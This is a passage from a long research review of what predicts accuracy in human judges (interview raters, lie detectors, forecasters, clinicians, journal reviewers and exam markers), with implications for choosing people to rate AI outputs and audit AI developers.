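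The average of 0.31 still calls for some caution, because it rests on about 1,100 people and De Kock, Lievens and Born reviewed some of their own research. The answer key may also inflate the correlation. If the people who wrote the test and the people who set the true scores share beliefs about personality, a participant with those beliefs will do well on both measures, even if the beliefs are wrong.

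This research gives no reason to think that dispositional reasoning would help someone judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct. A comparable test for that job would cover the errors that chatbots tend to make.

### Experience and confidence

The evidence is mixed on whether experienced raters judge people more accurately. De Kock and colleagues cite one study in which experienced raters were somewhat more accurate and another in which experience had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy. Borman (1979) found no meaningful relationship among 146 people. In a later study by Borman and Hallam, experienced raters were slightly worse at observing what happened (−0.16).

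De Kock and colleagues expected experience to help because people refine their ideas about others by seeing how their judgements turn out. Many interviewers rarely see this, because they don't learn how the people they rejected would have done and may hear little about the people they hired. Experience without such feedback could easily make interviewers more consistent without making them more accurate. Few of the studies counted years in the job being assessed rather than years of rating people, and the two may have different effects.

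The evidence that confidence predicts accuracy is slightly better. In a study of 194 people, raters' belief in their own ability to rate had a medium to large correlation with accuracy (roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the review's scale). Another study tested confidence twice and found one medium correlation and one negligible one. Two studies are too few to justify asking applicants how good they think they are, especially as applicants have a reason to exaggerate.

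### Leniency and accuracy

Employers often look for signs of bad rating that they can spot without knowing the correct ratings. Psychologists call these signs rating errors, and the most familiar is leniency, the habit of giving high marks. Another is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises a person's marks on everything. De Kock and colleagues excluded studies of these errors from their review because a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer (1989) had found an average correlation of only 0.05 between rating errors and accuracy.

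A small example shows how this can happen. Two raters score five candidates from 1 to 7:

| Candidate | Experts' score | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Rater A is lenient by a full point but ranks the candidates perfectly, so A's scores have a correlation of 1 with the experts' scores. Rater B is not lenient, but B's scores have a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts'. An employer who screened out lenient raters would keep B and reject A, who is better at telling which candidates are stronger.

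The employer usually has no experts' scores for comparison and sees only that rater A's average is higher than rater B's. If the two rated different candidates, A may have seen better ones. The halo effect is hard to detect for the same reason. A rater who gives a candidate similar marks for every part of a job may be right, because people who are good at one part are often good at the others.

With a correlation of 0.05, choosing raters by their leniency is barely better than choosing them at random. An employer would do better to score applicants on items with reference answers, using a measure of whether they can tell good from bad. Leniency still matters when a pass depends on a fixed mark, because rater A would pass candidates who should fail unless somebody subtracted the extra point.

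### From the laboratory to the workplace

About 81% of the studies took place in a laboratory, and only three were field studies. The median study had 143 participants. Only 3.8% of the studies, about two, judged raters solely by whether their ratings predicted an outcome, such as a candidate's later job performance. De Kock and colleagues acknowledge that little is therefore known about who produces ratings that predict such outcomes.

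Laboratory studies also remove most of the reasons for giving a dishonest rating. De Kock and colleagues distinguish a judgement, which is private, from a rating, which other people will see. A manager may know that an employee is mediocre and still give him a high mark to keep the peace or to make her department look good. An accurate judge can therefore be an inaccurate rater, and an intelligence test won't identify which applicants will distort their ratings.

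The result for conscientiousness may depend especially on the setting, because an hour in a laboratory takes much less self-discipline than months of comparing chatbot answers. The laboratory figure of 0.01 is good evidence that conscientious people have no special insight into others, but weaker evidence that they would be no better at a year of repetitive rating.

### The dispute over the good judge

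All these correlations depend on some people being consistently better judges than others. Many psychologists came to doubt this because people in studies of first impressions seemed to differ very little in how accurately they judged a stranger's personality. If so, a hiring test would have hardly any difference in skill to predict.

Rogers and Biesanz's *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2018) offers an explanation based on the psychologist David Funder's model, in which an accurate judgement requires four steps. The person being judged has to do something relevant to the trait, and do it where the judge can see it. The judge then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The first two steps depend largely on the person being judged. If either fails, the judge has no relevant behaviour to interpret, so a skilled judge will do no better than a poor one.

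The model therefore predicts that good judges will stand out only when they judge "good targets", people whose behaviour reveals what they are like. Rogers and Biesanz found this pattern in four large samples. The tendency to see others favourably didn't depend on the target in the same way. This suggests that assessors can detect a rater's leniency with almost any material, but need material with enough information to detect skill.

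The finding supports the idea that some people judge others more accurately than most, but only for some tasks. It also affects how an employer should build a test for raters. Items that everyone gets right, or on which even experts can only guess, won't distinguish between applicants. Useful items are ones that a skilled person can answer and an unskilled person often can't.

### Detecting lies

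Lie detection is the best-studied case of a judgement in which people hardly differ. In Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges, people without training or special aids correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

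In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, a meta-analysis of 108 studies and 16,537 people, Aamodt and Custer (2006) looked for characteristics that predict how accurately someone detects lies. Experience, education, confidence, age and sex were not significantly related to accuracy. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other members of the public. There were too few studies to draw conclusions about personality.

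Bond and DePaulo's figures also show roughly how much judges differ. The average judge scored 4 percentage points above guessing, which they report as about 0.40 standard deviations, so one standard deviation between judges is about 10 points. Luck alone would produce this much spread among people of identical ability who each judged 25 statements. Science News' *Lie defectives* summarises a separate analysis of individual differences that Bond and DePaulo published in 2008. They found that almost nobody, including people with long experience of liars, does better than chance would suggest. The people being judged differed more, since some are easy to read and others aren't, and some seem credible whether or not they are telling the truth.

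The likely reason is that liars give little away. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of meta-analyses, people rarely rely on the wrong signs. The behaviour that makes someone look dishonest overlaps considerably with the behaviour that really does accompany lying, but the real signs are too faint to be much use. Training helps somewhat, by about a third of a standard deviation in the 30 studies that Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*

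Some researchers argue that certain people judge others better than most. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at telling whether people on videotape were lying about their opinions. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman later claimed to have found 29 "wizards" of lie detection, but Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On lie detection "Wizards"*, calculated that chance could explain the results. According to Science News, O'Sullivan responds to such criticism by saying that differences in skill appear if researchers test the right people.

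She may be right about some specialists, since an average over ordinary police officers can't rule out a few exceptional groups. But testing many people and keeping the best will always produce apparent experts. If 1,000 people each judge ten statements, with a 54% chance of being right on each, about 20 will get at least nine right. An employer who recruits the top scorers on a short test runs the same risk, and can reduce it by retesting them on new items. If the 20 were merely lucky, probably none would get at least nine right again.

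Aamodt and Custer raise another concern, that the experiments may have been too artificial. Participants mostly watched strangers who had nothing to lose if caught, without knowing how those strangers normally behave. Outside the laboratory, people often catch a lie because the story makes no sense or contradicts an earlier statement. A detective who is good at checking stories would have had little chance to show it in these studies, which tested how well people read manner more than how well they investigate claims.

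## Forecasters: what predicts accuracy about future events

Forecasters work under better conditions than the people in lie-detection experiments because they can spend weeks looking things up. Researchers can check the forecasts against what happened, so they don't need an expert panel to decide the right answer. In a forecasting tournament, hundreds of people answer questions from the same list under one scoring rule. This makes it easier to tell good judges from bad ones than in the research on interviewers, where the "true scores" were opinions.

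### The Brier score

Most tournaments measure accuracy with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

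Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 100% instead, it is 0.20, and if she reports 50%, it is 0.25.

A single score says little about skill, because events that are 80% likely still fail to happen a fifth of the time.

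Some researchers add up the squared differences for every possible answer, including "no". That doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the 80% forecast scores 0.08 or 1.28, and the scale runs from 0 to 2.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project beat the other groups two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of its forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over those two years. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their forecasts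 at any time.

All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before starting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question to avoid mistaking a choice of easy questions for skill.

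The average forecaster scored 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, while someone who gave every possible answer an equal chance would have scored 0.53. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. By the attenuation formula, that much noise lowers a correlation by only about 6%, so it cannot explain a weak correlation between a test and accuracy here.

The correlations below have their signs reversed, so that a positive number means better forecasts.

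| What the researchers measured | When an employer could know it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (matrix puzzles) | Before hiring | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | Before hiring | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Cognitive reflection | Before hiring | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Before hiring | 0.10 |
| Numeracy (three questions) | Before hiring | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | The employer decides | 0.30 |
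| Training in probability | The employer decides | 0.17 |
| Forecasts made per question | On the job | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | On the job | 0.30 |
| Number of questions attempted | On the job | −0.07 |

Cognitive reflection tests contain problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, test-takers judge whether roses must be flowers, given that all flowers have petals and roses have petals (it doesn't follow). The numeracy test was too easy to be useful, since at least 86% of the forecasters got each question right.

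Fluid reasoning predicted accuracy about as well as ability tests predict performance in ordinary jobs before statistical corrections. These forecasters were unusually able and did nearly as well on cognitive reflection as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the correlation would probably be higher among applicants whose ability varied more. The correlation also fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that it would fall if practice makes up for differences in ability. An ability test may therefore be less useful to an employer who expects people to stay for years than to one who needs good forecasts next month.

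Actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy surprisingly poorly. These forecasters rated how far they agreed with statements about weighing evidence, and their average score was 5.9 out of 7, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Once the researchers controlled for reasoning, knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer significantly improved the prediction, though it made a small contribution in a second analysis. Two related measures, a dislike of ambiguity and seeing oneself as a person of one big idea, were no better at predicting accuracy.

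### What shows only on the job

Reasoning, knowledge and open-mindedness combined had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. Updating often and taking time over a forecast, which the researchers could observe only during the tournament, had a combined correlation of 0.54. An employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better forecaster 60% of the time using the first set of measures and 68% of the time using the second. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that these combined correlations would be lower in a new group of people.

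Frequent updating does not show that someone had better judgement to begin with, because diligence probably explains much of its 0.49 association with accuracy. Questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a forecaster who follows the news and revises her estimate will score better than an equally shrewd one who doesn't. When the researchers looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations held up.

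The tests barely predict this diligence. Fluid reasoning correlated at 0.17 with how often people updated their forecasts, and actively open-minded thinking, which is supposed to be a willingness to revise one's views, correlated at only 0.05.

The number of forecasts a person submits is a crude measure of updating, because some submissions merely repeat the previous forecast. Atanasov and his co-authors (2021) studied more than 400,000 forecasts from four years of a tournament, and separated how often people updated, how far they moved, and how often they restated their previous forecast. An employer who rewarded the raw count would encourage people to resubmit unchanged forecasts.

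### Past accuracy against psychological tests

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used a second IARPA tournament, run in 2018 and 2019, to compare tests with track records as predictors of accuracy. The first season had 326 volunteers and 188 questions. The second had 547 paid workers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 398 questions.

For the first season, they estimated each volunteer's skill from the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to work out how much weight each kind of information deserved, and then predicted accuracy on the last 64. The psychological tests, combined with each other, correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on those final questions. The result for past accuracy depended on how the researchers calculated it:

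| Information used to predict accuracy on the last 64 questions | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No track record | – | 0.22 |
| Past accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of each question | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Also adjusted for how far ahead people forecast | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Also giving more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In a comparison of 202 forecasters, only the most elaborate measure of past accuracy predicted future accuracy significantly better than the tests did. Adding the tests to a well-calculated track record did not improve the predictions. The simplest measure was barely better than the tests, even though it adjusted for question difficulty. An employer who compares raw averages from people who did different work could easily lose the whole advantage of a track record.

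After as few as 20 questions had closed, data from the tournament predicted later performance better than the tests did. Among volunteers, the number of forecasts a person made was a better predictor than their accuracy until about 40 questions had closed. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session and so differed less in effort, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

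Open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.20 among the volunteers in the first season, depending on the scoring method, but at only 0.00 to 0.04 among the paid workers in the second. The questionnaire was also less reliable in the second season (0.24, compared with 0.64). That would reduce a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.12, so lower reliability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Education was the strongest predictor among the volunteers when all the background measures were considered together, but it was useless among the workers, only 11% of whom had a degree. Scores on a number-series completion test correlated with accuracy in both seasons (0.15 to 0.18, then 0.30).

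Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, conclude that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. Forecasting skill has also held up on retesting, which was never convincingly shown for lie-detection "wizards". In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions, and the two groups remained about half a standard deviation apart over the next two years. The project also put its top 2%, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years, although people chosen partly for their luck should have become less accurate. Some of their sustained accuracy must be due to the elite teams, since teamwork improved ordinary forecasters too.

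### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

According to the newsletter *Telling the Future*, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecaster needs to answer about 100 questions to build a track record, which took nine months in the project. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, and its academic partners have tried to develop a test that could be used instead.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of tasks that takes about 103 minutes and produces 20 separate scores. Some tasks are familiar, such as matrix puzzles and number series, while others are closer to forecasting. One measures denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number. In another, people revise a probability as new evidence arrives. In the first study,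 170 people recruited on Facebook did the tasks and forecast 15 quantities from economics, politics and entertainment. The second study had 1,194 people and 36 questions.

The combined scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.70 in the first study and 0.67 in the second. In the first study, the correlation was 0.61 for a 17-minute selection of tasks and 0.67 for a 38-minute one. For the denominator neglect tasks alone, which take a few minutes, it was above 0.5. Merkle and colleagues simulated a version in which a computer chooses each person's next task based on the results so far. Most people in the simulation got the tasks in much the same order, so a fixed order would work nearly as well.

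These correlations are more than twice the 0.31 from the Good Judgment Project. Range restriction explains some of the difference, since people on Facebook vary more than graduates who volunteer for a tournament. But the range restriction formula raises 0.31 to 0.67 only if test scores vary nearly three times as much on Facebook, which seems too much. The kind of forecasting probably also matters. Merkle's participants made numerical forecasts about quantities that change over time, in a survey much like the ones that contained the tests. Anyone who was careless or bad with numbers would do poorly on both the forecasts and the tests. The tournament forecasters had months to read the news, argue with teammates and change their minds, so other qualities could also affect their accuracy.

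The full Forecasting Proficiency Test takes an hour and adds real forecasting questions to the cognitive tasks. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, reports that it explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. *Telling the Future* reports that an earlier version explained over 60%, and the cognitive tasks alone about 40%. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from having people forecast, which makes the test partly a work sample. The forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, so the full test gives up some of the speed of using cognitive tasks alone.

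No other predictor discussed so far comes close to 0.87, but the figure is less useful to an employer than it looks because the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Merkle and colleagues found the same for most of the cognitive tasks. A third of the superforecasters who took the full test scored below the 75th percentile, so an employer who hired only from the top quarter would have turned them away. The top 20% of ordinary test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on the questions given. This may mean that forecasting talent is common but undiscovered, or that a short test doesn't measure what superforecasters do best, which is to keep working on a question for months. The test therefore makes most sense as a first filter to remove the weakest applicants, followed by a longer trial for the rest.

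### Experts and selected generalists

Modern research on forecasters grew out of doubts about experts. For a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the chances of political events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or the fall of Mikhail Gorbachev. According to a summary by Mellers and colleagues, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Experts who drew on many small ideas were less overconfident than those who relied on one big theory.

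Knowledge is still useful, despite Tetlock's result. In the Good Judgment Project, political knowledge predicted accuracy almost as well as fluid reasoning did. The two were nearly unrelated (correlations of 0.05 to 0.08), so an employer gains by testing both. Experts can also do well when feedback is quick. Önkal, Yates and colleagues (2003) compared 40 professional currency forecasters with 57 well-informed amateurs on exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals were usually more accurate, but many amateurs beat many professionals, so job title was not a safe guide to an individual's accuracy.

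In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Both groups forecast long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, along with near-term events that could be used to check their accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, on the 38 near-term questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were equally accurate overall and both did much better than educated members of the public.

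So proven forecasters without specialist knowledge did about as well as specialists without a proven forecasting record. The format may partly explain this, since participants tried to persuade each other and could borrow good arguments from the other group. The result also doesn't show how well people with both expertise and a strong forecasting record would do, though choosing them is probably the best option where there are enough of them.

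Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Language models scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off than the experts. This is some evidence for preferring specialists when the subject is changing quickly, since generalists tend to extrapolate from past trends, which works badly when the trend speeds up. But the three results count for little more than one, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all three.

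*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Selection cannot easily fix this, because tournament researchers rank people against each other. If nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the top-ranked person may simply be the one who underestimated least.

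### How far this carries to raters and auditors

The main finding should carry over well to people who rate AI outputs. An employer with good reference answers can test an applicant on 100 items in a day or two, without waiting for events, and so can measure accuracy directly where a forecasting tournament would have to rely on psychological tests. The warning about crude track records also applies, because scores need to be adjusted for difficulty when raters label different items. Updating has no obvious equivalent in a job where people label each answer only once.

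Auditors are much harder to assess this way. If an auditor does five audits a year and reaches one overall conclusion in each, 100 scored judgements would take 20 years. An employer could get more scored judgements from each audit by asking for probabilities on specific claims that can be checked later, such as whether outside testers will get past a certain safeguard within three months. Twenty such claims per audit would produce 100 in a year, though they would provide less evidence than 100 independent claims because claims about the same company tend to be right or wrong together.

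Auditors, like interviewers, may learn little from experience because they seldom find out whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues point out that their forecasters constantly saw their scores and rankings, whereas intelligence analysts often make predictions too vague to score. Auditors' conditions and incentives are closer to the analysts'. Analysts report threats more readily after being criticised for missing one, as happened after the September 2001 attacks, and less readily after being criticised for a false alarm, as happened over Iraq's weapons. An auditor who has just missed a serious flaw may likewise start warning too readily. The Brier score treats misses and false alarms alike, so it would help to record the auditor's probability separately from the decision to raise an alarm.

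Researchers can score forecasters before outcomes are known by comparing their forecasts with the crowd's average. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) propose such scores in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, and *Telling the Future* describes them as almost as effective as scoring against real outcomes. Proxy scores work because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average, but errors shared by the whole crowd remain. For example, a forecaster who had correctly expected rapid progress on AI benchmarks in 2022 would have received a bad proxy score for disagreeing with the crowd.

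## Clinicians, journal reviewers and exam markers: what experience adds

People who recruit clinicians, journal reviewers and exam markers usually look for experience and qualifications. Years of experience barely predict performance in ordinary jobs, but that finding rests mostly on supervisors' ratings, which cover much more than judgement, so experienced people might still judge more accurately. In these three groups, researchers have compared people's backgrounds directly with the quality of their judgements.

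### Clinicians

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians. The clinicians judged mental health matters, such as diagnoses and how patients would fare, or other matters such as personality and choice of career. Those with more experience, which could mean time in practice or further education, were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The effect was small but reliable, and was consistent across the other factors the researchers tested.

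An employer who picked the more experienced of two clinicians would get the more accurate one about 53% of the time. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 between experience and accuracy, close to the 0.07 for experience in hiring research. Noisy accuracy scores can't explain much of why the correlation is so low, because even if their reliability were only 0.36, the true correlation would be just 0.10.

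Spengler and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of almost 13% in accuracy, which makes it sound more impressive than it is. The figure seems to come from a convention that presents a correlation of 0.06 as a rise in the success rate from 47% to 53%. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, or about 13% of the original 47%.

Newer research supports this result. A 2014 conference paper, *Experience in Clinical Judgment*, pooled studies published from 1997 to 2010 that covered 6,685 clinicians, and found an effect of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26).

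Experience may help more at the very start of a career than either average indicates. Many of the studies compared people whose experience did not differ much. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot, and found one of the largest effects in the 2009 meta-analysis, 1.71 standard deviations. This is only one study, but it is consistent with the idea that some training helps a great deal and later years add little. If so, an employer would gain almost nothing by choosing someone with twenty years of experience over someone with five.

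Experience doesn't seem to help much with prognosis either, where researchers can check predictions against outcomes. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* covers 17 studies of whether some clinicians are better than others at predicting how long dying patients will live. In one, from 2005, radiation oncologists' accuracy did not depend on their years of experience, and they tended to be too optimistic. In another, doctors did no better than nurses. *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion* (2025) reports a similar result for predicting whether a broken bone will heal.

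For the general quality of doctors' work, the evidence is even less favourable to experience. A 2005 paper, *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*, covered 62 evaluations. Performance fell with years in practice on every outcome in 32 of them, and on some outcomes in another 13. It rose with experience in only two, and rose and then fell in two more. The remaining 13 found no relationship. But these evaluations measured quality of care, which is different from accuracy of judgement. A doctor who still practises what she learned 25 years ago may do badly against current guidelines even if she thinks carefully about each patient.

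Clinicians' confidence is a slightly better guide to their accuracy than their experience is. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The true figure may be a little higher, because there were signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, so confidence may be less useful for choosing raters who will make hundreds of them.

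### Journal reviewers

A scientific journal asks outside researchers to look for weaknesses in a manuscript and report them to an editor. Peer review is closer to auditing than diagnosis is, because the reviewer examines someone else's work and has to justify the criticism in writing.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where an editor scores every review from 1 to 5 (3 is satisfactory, 4 superior and 5 outstanding). They asked the journal's regular reviewers about their careers and training, and 306 of the 430 gave usable answers. Over four years, 32 editors scored these reviewers' 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts.

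Callaham and Tercier compared acceptable reviews (scores of 3 or more) with unacceptable ones, because a journal that struggles to find reviewers mainly needs to avoid bad reviewers. They also compared reviews that scored 4 or 5 with those that scored 3, because a journal with plenty of volunteers can look for excellence. The table shows odds ratios after controlling for the reviewers' other characteristics. A ratio above 1 means people with the characteristic wrote better reviews.

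| Reviewer's background | Share of reviewers | Acceptable or not | Excellent or only satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 57% | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has reviewed grant applications at a high level | 41% | 1.89 | no clear relationship |
| Sits on a journal's editorial board | 40% | no clear relationship | 1.79 |
| Has served on a research ethics board | 34% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
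| Has a degree in statistics or epidemiology | 31% | weak positive trend | no clear relationship |
| Has formal training in critical appraisal | 57% | no clear relationship | no clear relationship |
| Has led a grant-funded project | 62% | no clear relationship | no clear relationship |
| Is an associate or full professor | 61% | no clear relationship | no clear relationship |

Even the clearest of these relationships would be little use to an editor. If reviewers at other hospitals had a 91% chance of writing an acceptable review, an odds ratio of 1.85 would give those at university hospitals a 95% chance. The researchers also tested a model that combined all the characteristics. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would pick out the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For excellent and satisfactory reviews, the figure was 53%.

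People who had finished their training within the past ten years wrote somewhat better reviews than their seniors. According to the paper's abstract, this remained true after controlling for other characteristics, but its detailed results don't list youth among the significant predictors.

Callaham and Tercier conclude that no easily identifiable type of training or experience predicts how well someone reviews. That is fair for a journal choosing among established reviewers, but less certain for one choosing among new applicants. The *Annals* stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, and only 7% of the reviews scored that low, so the data include few very poor reviewers. Credentials might still help to screen out such people when they apply. Noise in the editors' scores is less likely to explain why training and experience didn't predict review quality, because the results did not change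 when the researchers used each person's average score.

Four earlier studies summarised by Callaham and Tercier found only slightly more support for credentials. At the *BMJ*, Black and colleagues (1998) found that younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics tended to write better reviews, but these attributes together explained only 2% of the variation in quality. At another journal, high-status reviewers produced the lowest share of good reviews and refused the most requests to review.

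Evans and colleagues (1993) studied 201 reviewers. A reviewer had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the manuscript. A reviewer who met none of these conditions had a 7% chance. But only 4% of the reviewers met all four, and the last depends on the journal's decision to hide authors' names rather than on any quality of the reviewer. Only three editors scored the reviews, using an unvalidated scale, and they may have scored people they knew more generously.

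Callaham and Charles McCulloch later analysed almost 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 people over 14 years at the same journal. After adjusting for how strictly different editors marked, they found that 92% of reviewers got worse over time, according to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*. Science News' *Peer review*, which covers an early presentation of the findings, reports a slow decline of about 0.04 points a year. At that rate, a typical reviewer would take more than 12 years to lose half a point, which Callaham considers enough for an editor to notice.

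Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) reports that the researchers suggest ageing as one possible cause of the decline. The way the journal chooses reviewers may also explain part of it. Reviewers who do well at first get more invitations, and some of them were just lucky, so their later scores would tend to fall even if their skill stayed the same. Either way, the study found no sign that reviewers improve with practice.

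Attempts to train reviewers have also had disappointing results. Callaham and Schriger (2002), in *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers*, tested a four-hour interactive workshop where people worked on a sample manuscript. Other researchers ran a randomised trial of training at a large general medical journal, and the *Annals* ran two randomised trials of written feedback from editors. Callaham and Tercier report that none of this conventional training had an effect. At the conference that Science News covered, Callaham said that written feedback had made poor reviewers worse.

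Mentoring looked better at first. The *Annals* asked some of its best reviewers to help 17 newer ones with at least three manuscripts over two years, and compared the newer reviewers with 15 people of similar experience who had no mentor. The mentored group scored about a point higher in the first year, a large difference on this scale, but the two groups were about level by the second year. The early scores may have reflected the mentors' contributions more than what the newcomers had learned. With groups this small, chance could also explain some of the pattern.

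### Exam markers

Of the three groups, exam markers do the work most similar to an AI rater's. They read a written answer, compare it with a marking guide and score it. Many countries require markers to be teachers, but a shortage of markers in Britain led researchers to test whether that is necessary.

Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking*, recruited 57 English graduates to mark a national English test for 14-year-olds. Some had no teaching experience, some had just trained as teachers, some had taught for at least three years but never marked this kind of exam, and the rest had both taught and marked. Everyone took two days of training, marked the work of the same 98 pupils and received comments from the chief marker on ten of the papers. Royal-Dawson and Baird treated the chief marker's marks as correct.

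| Group | Whole test | Shakespeare reading task | Shakespeare writing task | Pupils placed at the same level as by the chief marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates (17) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Trainee teachers (16) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Teachers (15) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Experienced markers (9) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 59% |

The middle three columns are average correlations with the chief marker's marks. The groups did not differ significantly on the general reading and writing sections, which the table leaves out. Teaching experience made a difference only on the two Shakespeare tasks, and this lowered the graduates' and trainees' correlations for the whole test. Even so, the graduates placed pupils at the right level as often as the experienced markers did, and the level mattered most because it was the result pupils received.

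Royal-Dawson and Baird think teachers did better at marking Shakespeare because the marking guide could not list every acceptable answer, and teachers knew what to expect from pupils of that age who had studied the play. They propose matching markers to questions. Almost anyone, or a machine, can mark a question if the guide covers all the possible answers. When the guide has to be vague, the marker needs to know the subject, and when the question also depends heavily on what pupils were taught, the marker should be a teacher.

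The graduates also varied more. On the Shakespeare reading task, their correlations with the chief marker ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the experienced markers. An employer who insisted on experience would have avoided the weakest graduates but also turned away the person with the highest correlation on that task. The experienced group's consistency may not come from experience, because the researchers accepted only people who had already marked this test to an acceptable standard. An earlier study found that people with more years of marking marked better, but exam boards keep the reliable markers and drop the others, so good marking may lead to long service rather than result from it.

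*Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008) compared experienced examiners with four other groups, including people without a degree. The groups marked 50 pupils' answers to each of 23 questions from a biology exam for 16-year-olds. Experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time, biology teachers 92%, biology graduates 89%, other graduates 88% and people without a degree 87%.

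The type of question again made a large difference. Thirteen questions required only simple steps from the marker, such as looking for a particular word, and every group marked them almost perfectly. The gaps between groups came mainly from the ten questions where markers had to weigh up what the pupil had written.

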